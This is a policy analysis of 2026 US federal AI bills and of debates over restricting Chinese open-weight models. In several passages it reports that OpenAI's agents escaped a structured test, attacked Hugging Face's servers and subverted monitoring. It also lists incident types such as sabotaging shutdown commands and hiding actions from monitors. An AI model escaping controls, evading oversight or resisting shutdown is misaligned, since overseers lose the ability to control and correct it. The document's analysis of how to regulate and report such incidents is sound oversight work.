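Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the bill. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices for cloud computing. SB 1047 used the same figure, though it also required 10^26 operations. The duties fall on a "covered entity", which must meet three conditions at once:

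- It operates such a system, or another system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A developer that only posts weights for download probably fails the second condition, because a file on a website is neither a hosted service nor an interface to a running model, though "similar mechanism" could arguably cover it. The developer would usually fail the revenue condition too, since free weights earn little directly. But a covered entity doesn't need to have trained the model, so a cloud company that earns enough from someone else's model can qualify.

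Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write a rule on shutting down AI models. Covered entities would need the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users or only suspicious ones, and shut the model down completely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown command, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or moving customers to an earlier version, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

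After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

The bill deals with open weights in a single clause. The department would have to update the definitions of a covered entity and the covered technology within 90 days, and then every year. Among other factors, it would have to consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The clause does not specify whether releasing weights openly should count for or against coverage. Open-weight developers cannot shut down other people's copies, and different Secretaries could treat that as a reason either to exempt them or to include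 them.

Applying the shutdown duty to copies a developer doesn't control would come close to a ban on release. The final version of SB 1047 limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer", but the Kill Switch Act has no such limit. An open-weight developer could therefore be sure of complying only by keeping the weights private. The bill does exempt anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and the department could not remove that exemption. A restrictive licence might allow some releases, but it would exclude the businesses that most want open weights.

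The missing limit could cause trouble even under the current definitions. A company that earns $500 million a year from hosted access to a model and also publishes the weights would be a covered entity, and would have to be able to "shut down such technology". The sensible reading is that this means only the copies the company runs itself, but the bill does not include that limit. Congress could add it by borrowing four words from SB 1047.

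### Would it have covered the Hugging Face intrusion?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites the attack on Hugging Face and the June controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". But the published draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI identified its models, so it fits the intrusion only loosely.

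The main difficulty is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a structured test when they attacked. Supporters could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI's environment stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet. They could add that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test.

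OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Red-teaming is structured testing with certain extra features, including a controlled environment, so other structured testing may lack a controlled environment. This reading is plausible, but it would let a company avoid reporting an escape by pointing out how badly it had secured the test. It makes more sense to read the bill as requiring a report of the attack. Still, a legal duty should not depend on this argument during an emergency, and an amendment could limit the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

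The revenue condition is also a problem if the $500 million has to come from the particular model involved. OpenAI would then not have been a covered entity for either model, because one was an unreleased prototype that had earned nothing and the other, GPT-5.6, had not been on sale in 2025. A court would probably count revenue from all of a company's covered models together, since otherwise every new model would fall outside the law for its first months on the market.

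If OpenAI lost on both points, the incident would easily count as a loss of control. The bill's definition covers a model that pursues an unintended goal or subverts monitoring, and the outside investigators found agents doing both. But a kill switch would have helped little, because OpenAI could already stop the test once its staff noticed the attack, and the bill does not require monitoring.

The sponsors' claim about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is weaker. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against the models, but on the public facts, officials would still have needed that law under the bill. They could use the bill's emergency power only after a covered incident. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but neither model had escaped control or caused the damage the bill describes.

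Another of Moran's bills fits the intrusion better, although its text is older. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in a draft dated June 23, would give developers seven days to report a model that tries to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems. It excludes test behaviour only if the behaviour came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production, and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly in deployment. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify, since OpenAI had not set out to elicit it. The bill also covers near misses in which luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented harm.

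The Incident Reporting Act could apply to people who modify open weights. The Commerce Department would set thresholds, and anyone who fine-tuned a downloaded model past one of them would become a covered developer. The bill has no revenue minimum, so this might include a university laboratory. The laboratory would have to report what it found, but it could still publish the model.

### The FRONTIER Act's thresholds and tiers

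The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that its lead sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released on June 4. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text that covered jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. The draft would have blocked state laws regulating the development of any AI model for three years, and its transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The bill introduced in July keeps the part on frontier models, narrows the preemption and drops the expiry dates.

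The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and operates in interstate or foreign commerce. It adds duties in tiers, and a company enters a higher tier only if both its revenue and its AI development spending over the previous three years exceed that tier's thresholds.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
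|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency report at release; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | The above, plus a published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

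A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of this system. The official could raise the thresholds but never lower them, and so could not later use regulation to extend the rules to companies below today's limits. The official would also set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks, which SB 53 leaves to the companies.

The yearly audits, like those in Illinois, would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework. At least every six months, the licensed verification organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were good enough, meaning that the expected benefits of a model outweighed its catastrophic risk. They could recommend changes but not veto a release. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

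Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, claimed in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill covers "only" the handful of companies with the most powerful models, and not startups. That is true of the expensive duties, but a startup that trains a model above the compute threshold would still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, whatever its revenue.

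The reporting duty is broader than California's, because a loss of control or unauthorised access to weights would count even if nobody was hurt. Its exception for tests applies only to models that deceive their developers. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore very likely have been reportable as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the phrase. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report from when it knew enough to believe that an incident had occurred. It knew enough by July 20 at the latest, and arguably on July 5, when staff found that agents had taken over the package store.

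Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the breakout in the same announcement and objected to such incidents staying "behind closed doors". The bill would still allow them to stay mostly out of public view. Developers would report to the Under Secretary confidentially, and state attorneys general could ask for copies. Congress would get anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2028.

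### Weight release and emergency orders

Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a form of deployment that requires a transparency report. It also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in deployment that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for what qualifies.

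This clause matters most to a company that sells access to a closed model and later decides to release its weights. The company might have to assess the model again and publish another report before or when it releases them. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment from a very large developer, which is reasonable because nobody can reverse a release. The clause does not require anyone to approve the release.

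The emergency powers are different because they can stop a release. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines "catastrophic" by the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison.

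By default, an order would also apply to modified versions of the model, including those that other people had fine-tuned or merged with another model, and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone with actual notice who acts "in concert or participation" with them. A researcher who had downloaded the weights and worked alone would probably not be bound, though a site that kept distributing them for the developer after receiving notice might be. The Secretary could therefore block a planned release or end official distribution, but could do little about copies already in use.

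In return, the bill would make this power the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That looks like a response to the June controls on Anthropic. Under the bill, the government would have had to give the company its reasons and justify the order at a hearing, and the company could eventually have gone to court. Officials could still try to avoid the clause by giving another reason, such as foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Lutnick's letter was so vague about its reasons that the bill might not have stopped it.

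Developers would also gain preemption of state laws. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the preemption. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate the people and companies that use AI.

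### Four companies under both bills

The two bills assign responsibility differently, as the following examples of imaginary companies show. Every model in these examples took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train.

The closed lab sells access to its model, has $20 billion in annual revenue, and spends more than it takes in. The American startup posts its weights, does not host the model, and has spent $600 million on AI over three years. The Chinese lab also posts its weights without hosting the model, but it has spent $2 billion on AI and earned $300 million from other products over the same period. The American cloud company downloaded the Chinese lab's weights and earned $600 million last year by running the model for customers, without training anything itself.

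| Company | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American lab | Covered | Covered in the highest tier |
| American startup releasing weights | Not covered, unless the department changes the definition | Covered in the lowest tier |
| Chinese lab releasing weights | Not covered, unless the department changes the definition | Probably covered in the middle tier, but hard to enforce |
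| American cloud company hosting the Chinese model | Covered | Not covered, because it did not train the model |

The startup would have a light burden. Even if it spent more than $1 billion, it would stay out of the FRONTIER Act's middle tier until its three-year revenue exceeded $50 million. A revenue test helps developers that give away their main product, so on this point the bill favours open weights.

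The FRONTIER Act would work badly against the Chinese lab. Offering weights to American users probably counts as operating in foreign commerce, so the lab would legally have to register in Washington, publish a framework and let an independent auditor inspect its records. But if it had no staff or assets in the United States, it could ignore these requirements. The bill does not prohibit Americans from downloading or running a model whose developer has failed to comply. American developers could fairly complain that they would bear costs their Chinese rivals could avoid.

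The Kill Switch Act applies to the Chinese model through the cloud company, which would have to be able to shut the model down and report incidents. The company can do both because the model runs on its own machines. The company might argue that the model is not a technology "of such covered entity", as the shutdown section requires, though that reading would defeat the purpose of covering hosts. If the company earned only $100 million from this model and the rest from other models, whether the Act covered it would again depend on whether the revenue condition applies to one model or to all of them together. A shutdown would not affect customers who had downloaded the weights.

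Neither result supports the accusation that these bills are a disguised ban on open weights, because the closed lab has by far the most duties under both. Whether it can also bear those duties most easily depends on costs and competition.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much more restrictive bill, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on September 23. In a one-page summary, they define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying it, and would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the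 sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

The bill was partly a reaction to the summer's incidents. Common Dreams reports that it followed the admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Casar told reporters that no other industry sets its own limits based on its own risk tolerance.

The summary does not mention open weights, but the bill would restrict them severely. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it prohibits developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, and it requires government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models below that level. People can distribute a model by posting its weights and acquire it by downloading them. A developer would therefore need permission before publishing any model that the new department classified as advanced. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That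 Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department could keep adjusting that threshold.

The definition of superintelligence is a particular problem for open-weight developers because it includes systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the prohibited level. Unlike a closed developer, which can control who modifies its model, an open-weight developer would have to predict what any capable stranger might add. SB 1047 would have required the same kind of prediction, but without prison as a possible penalty.

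The ban might also cover models that already exist. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists getting into secured systems without authorisation among the bill's criteria, which OpenAI's models did in July. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. It could still stop much frontier development, whether or not developers planned to release the weights.

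This bill comes closest to what LeCun had warned about, but it would also halt the companies he accused of wanting it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had backed the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

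An earlier federal bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have forbidden the deployment of a covered model, explicitly including open-source release, unless its developer took part in a government evaluation programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would also have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The testing requirement would have applied to open and closed models alike, and an open-weight developer that cooperated could still have published its model.

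### The Senate draft and the September accord

Senate leaders were meanwhile working on a bill with better chances than Sanders's. Reuters reported on September 11 that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for AI developers (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

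The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The reported terms revive the two parts of SB 1047 that most threatened open weights, the duty of care and the ban on unsafe releases. How much they would restrict open-weight models depends on details such as whether testers must assume that users will remove the safeguards. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models were advanced enough to qualify. If the rules continued to cover only the most advanced models, they would not apply to open-weight developers until those developers caught up.

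President Trump preferred voluntary measures and has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". In September he signed an accord on AI with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on steps such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left open the possibility of later regulation.

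The signatories have conflicting interests in open weights, so their agreement on voluntary audits does not show that they would agree on a statute. Voluntary audits also do not solve the central problem of enforcement, since a company can stop cooperating when an audit becomes inconvenient.

OpenAI has preferred federal rules to state ones since the debate over SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times counts Altman, Amodei and Musk among the technology leaders at odds with Trump over government oversight. A national law that overrode state ones would spare OpenAI from complying with several regimes, so its support is partly self-interested. But the FRONTIER Act would do more than preempt state laws. It would almost certainly put OpenAI in the top tier, where outside organisations would judge its safeguards at least twice a year and the Commerce Secretary could halt its work. A company that wanted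 only to escape state regulation would have reason to prefer the September accord combined with a bare ban on state laws.

### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

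The summer's incidents had already created some bipartisan pressure. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up work on AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Crowell & Moring count 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act and expect Lieu to push the Kill Switch Act again. The FRONTIER Act looks like the most plausible starting point for a compromise because it has Republican authors, gives the industry a national standard, and requires much more of the largest developers than any state does.

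Some of the competing proposals could affect open weights more than their titles suggest. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Depending on its wording, the ban might cover tools that remove refusals from downloaded models, while leaving the release of the models legal. Chris Murphy, who had demanded regulation "tomorrow" after Anthropic's espionage report, has joined Hawley in proposing to let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers. If "developer" included whoever originally published the weights, a company could be sued over copies it had no way to stop.

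Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House in January. Crowell & Moring reports that he wants federal transparency and safety requirements, with independently verified standards and fines for companies that violate them. The FRONTIER Act contains much of that, but its preemption clause would override most of SB 53. According to the Associated Press, members of Congress still have not agreed on whether federal rules should replace state rules.

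## Kimi K3 and the proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, while Congress worked on bills aimed mostly at closed models, the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had set off the debate by releasing Kimi K3 on July 16. The model beat the best American models on some tests. Some officials wanted sanctions, although nobody had reported a safety incident involving it. Within three weeks, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter against restricting open-weight models, and David Sacks, who still advised the White House from outside, had accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their competition.

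### Attempts before Kimi K3

American politicians had been trying to restrict Chinese models since January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 rivalled American models at a much lower reported cost. That month Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology and intellectual property from China. The bill made no progress, but read broadly, it would have covered anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's weights.

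In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. The company described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state, and suggested that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese equipment and models that threatened privacy and security. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI did not want to stop people from using models like DeepSeek's. According to the spokesperson, the company was proposing that foreign data centres give up risky Chinese technology in return for access to American chips.

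Bans limited to government use attracted more support. Associated Press' *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) reported in June that two Democrats and two Republicans had proposed keeping all Chinese AI systems out of federal agencies, and that several states and some federal agencies had already barred DeepSeek from official devices.

According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, officials spent part of 2025 considering broader measures: use of the Entity List, a security advisory, and an order making American hosts liable for breaches. The Commerce Department also drafted rules that would have used its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open-weight models. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four plans. But some of those officials, including the White House adviser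 Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time K3 appeared, and colleagues more worried about national security had become more vocal.

In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed that the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copied American models by distillation, and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently begun sharing information to detect such copying. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that two House committees also asked Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models that month.

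### What Kimi K3 changed

K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on a general text leaderboard, at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights on July 27, so officials had eleven days when the model was on sale but not yet downloadable.

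The security case for restricting K3 was weaker than the model's general reputation suggested. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that on July 23 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found K3's cyber capabilities to be significantly below those of other frontier models. A model's skill at building web pages is little indication of how dangerous it is. However, the British institute's estimate that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities suggests that the security problem was merely postponed.

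American companies were already using Chinese models heavily. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that two days after K3's release, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. The five came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.AI, and none was Moonshot's, so the shift had begun before K3. These rankings probably overstate the Chinese share of the market because they leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

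The same caution applies to a figure from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Its commentary *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* reports that open-weight models handled 54% of the text passing through a service run by the software company Vercel on August 25.

Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on an earlier version of Kimi and disclosed this only after the release. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for a customer service agent because, its chief executive said, Qwen was "fast and cheap". American companies that wanted a domestic open-weight model had to accept a weaker one. Nvidia's largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 47.7 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). K2.6 was already out of date when K3 appeared.

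The risk of sending American data to China, which critics of Chinese models often raise, applies mainly to services hosted there. Airbnb said that it ran its Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States. The more serious worry about downloaded models is hidden behaviour. For example, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek wrote insecure code when a request mentioned Tibet.

### The accusation of theft

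Officials soon had another argument when Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable. He called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but objected to covert copying on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for companies that copied models this way. According to Tom's Hardware, he had also told Fox Business that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems.

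The administration published too little evidence for outsiders to judge how much K3 was derived from Fable. The June export controls had limited Fable 5's public availability to less than three weeks in total before K3's release, so any copying of that model must have been fast. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been copied from OpenAI's.

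The accusation was politically useful because it gave officials a reason to punish particular Chinese companies without opposing open weights in general. It would also justify a much narrower response than a security argument would. An honestly trained model could be just as dangerous as a copied one, and a copied model that is bad at hacking might pose little danger except to competing companies.

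### What each option would have stopped

The officials involved disagreed. "It's not an argument with two sides, it's an argument with ten sides," one told WIRED. Bessent was among the most aggressive towards Chinese labs, though he also wanted Western countries to develop open-weight models faster. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took a hard line on distillation. Lutnick took a middle position and played down K3's abilities. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, vetted the proposals before they reached the president.

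The New York Times reported the options in August, citing current and former officials from government and industry. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, and limits on which models federal agencies could use. The table lists these alongside two of the ideas from 2025.

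| Option | What it would stop | What it would probably leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on a developer | Payments to the company and most other business with it | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Entity List | Unlicensed exports of American chips and technology to the company | Use of its published weights |
| Ban on cloud companies' dealings with a developer | Hosting contracts, and the developer's use of American data centres | Weights that users run on their own machines |
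| Liability for hosts | Hosting by companies that cannot guarantee security | Hosting by companies willing to take the risk |
| Procurement rules | Use by federal agencies, and perhaps by their contractors | Use by everyone else |
| Security advisory | Nothing directly | All use |

The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company. Axios describes it as a way to cut off American access without a licence, which overstates what a listing does by itself. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, now called Z.AI, to the list in January 2025. Eighteen months later, one of Z.AI's models was among the five most used on OpenRouter, and Hugging Face was using another to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents.

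Sanctions would go further, because the 1977 emergency-powers law that Huizenga's bill relies on could let the government forbid Americans to buy hosted service or licences from Moonshot. Free downloads would be harder to restrict, because the law exempts "informational materials" and a court might decide that published weights qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also thought an outright ban on freely available models could conflict with the First Amendment, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security considered procurement rules and published security findings more workable.

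The effect of banning cloud companies from dealing with Chinese labs would depend on whether the ban covered hosting the labs' models or only signing contracts with them. A cloud company can download free weights and offer the model to customers without a contract with the developer, so a ban on contracts alone would mostly limit the Chinese labs' own access to American computing power. If the ban also covered hosting, many small companies would lose the model, since few of them own machines that could run it.

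Companies might drop Chinese models long before any rule required them to. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, wrote that the government could create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He added that the government should avoid scaring the largest cloud companies into dropping Chinese models, because startups would then turn to less reputable hosts. The Decoder presents this as a prediction, although Ball called it "a happy middle ground", which sounds more like a recommendation. A bank or hospital would have good reason to drop Chinese models, because it answers to regulators and can usually afford an American model.

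Some people who wanted to slow Chinese labs preferred not to restrict their models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, one speaker argued for cutting the labs off from American computing power, which they need to train models and serve them worldwide. This would not affect weights already in circulation, but it could delay or weaken the next release.

### The open letter of July 24

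Startups organised first. On July 22 the Little Tech Association, which represents roughly 200 of them, wrote to Kratsios and Lutnick that restrictions could weaken American startups and give the AI giants a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one founder predicted hundreds of companies would "instantly die". That was surely an exaggeration for most of them, since a company can switch models, though one with thin margins might not survive the higher price.

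Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published a three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. The letter argues that open weights let businesses, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own models or paying frontier prices for routine work. It also says they create competition among cloud companies and chipmakers as well as model developers, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. The popularity of Chinese models among American companies is good evidence for the point about price.

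The signatories' argument about safety is less convincing. They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that many researchers studying an open model will find and fix its flaws. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had just admitted to, supported the first two points.

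The third depends on a comparison with open-source software that only partly holds. Programmers can read source code and release a fix, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, and releasing a corrected model doesn't change the old copies people keep. In his own statement on July 27, Amodei said it was at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders (Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The letter gives no data on which side would benefit more.

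The signatories' requests were modest: more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and tests, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted "targeted" legal action against unlawful copying. The letter never mentions China or Moonshot, so a company could sign it and still support sanctions on a Chinese lab for theft.

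The emphasis on American leadership also hid an awkward overlap with Beijing. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping had urged countries a week earlier to oppose overextending the idea of national security in AI, and that Huang had publicly praised Chinese models. Yet China's commitment to openness was doubtful too. *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's leading models.

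### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

Most of the first 25 signatories had a commercial reason to want cheap, capable models that anyone can run.

| Type of signatory | Examples | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | Nvidia, Dell | More buyers for their hardware |
| Developers that release weights | Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs | Freedom to publish their own models |
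| Companies that build on models | Replit, Perplexity, Box, ServiceNow | Lower costs and more choice |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, Hugging Face | More models to host |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Emergence Capital | Cheaper inputs for the startups they fund |
| Nonprofits | Mozilla, the Linux Foundation | A long-standing commitment to open software |

Nvidia's interest was especially strong. Forlini points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips, partly by designing their own. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines are much less likely to be able to design chips. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), Microsoft and Palantir had complained about the price of closed models, and their chief executives had argued that customers could control costs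 by running open ones.

Tom's Hardware observed that none of the first signatories sold a closed frontier model. That is fair if it means a model of their own, but Microsoft resells OpenAI's models, so it could profit whether customers preferred open or closed ones. CrowdStrike's researchers had documented both the insecure code and the hackers who used DeepSeek's model, yet the company signed a letter arguing that defenders need open models. As a security company, it has seen the risk at first hand, but it also has a financial interest in better defensive tools.

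Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon also appears on the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by August 3. Anthropic did not sign.

Google releases the open-weight Gemma models and sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service, so its signature was unsurprising. OpenAI had more to lose from cheap competition, but it had just had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, and Forlini suggests that it may have feared a government that decides which models companies can offer. The letter also committed OpenAI to nothing, and its wording did not rule out action against Chinese companies that copied American models.

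Nvidia separately launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which builds open tools for cyberdefence. The Decoder reports that the alliance grew from a handful of members to more than 230, but the letter has a similar number of signatories, so The Decoder may have confused the two figures.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic ask for restrictions?

Sacks made his accusation on X on July 19: "The leading closed labs want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." In the posts Axios quoted, he said the labs had "laid their cards on the table" but gave no example of a lab asking for a ban.

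His assessment of K3 changed within a week, though he opposed regulation both times. On July 17 he called K3's results "concerning" and used them to argue that regulation would make America lose the AI race to China. By July 23, when restrictions on Chinese models had become the more immediate possibility, he was writing that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" because American models were still ahead.

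OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned about Chinese models but have shown little public support for a general ban. OpenAI's March 2025 submission is the clearest request for restrictions, even allowing for the spokesperson's narrower explanation. In July 2026, an OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor. Anthropic's Jack Clark told a House committee in June 2025 that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "imbued with authoritarianism", but he asked for export controls on chips.

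Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies warned policymakers about risks, which is a weaker claim than its headline makes. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models were "not an argument against openness", and called for a national framework under which the government could evaluate new models quickly. The company did not explain how open models would fit into that framework. Brockman said he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese models, but his denial did not cover OpenAI's lobbyists. Altman wrote on July 24, before OpenAI signed the letter, that he was "glad to see" it.

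Anthropic declined to comment on the New York Times report, but Amodei denied in his July statement that the company had ever advocated a ban. The mandatory tests he wants could still burden open-weight developers.

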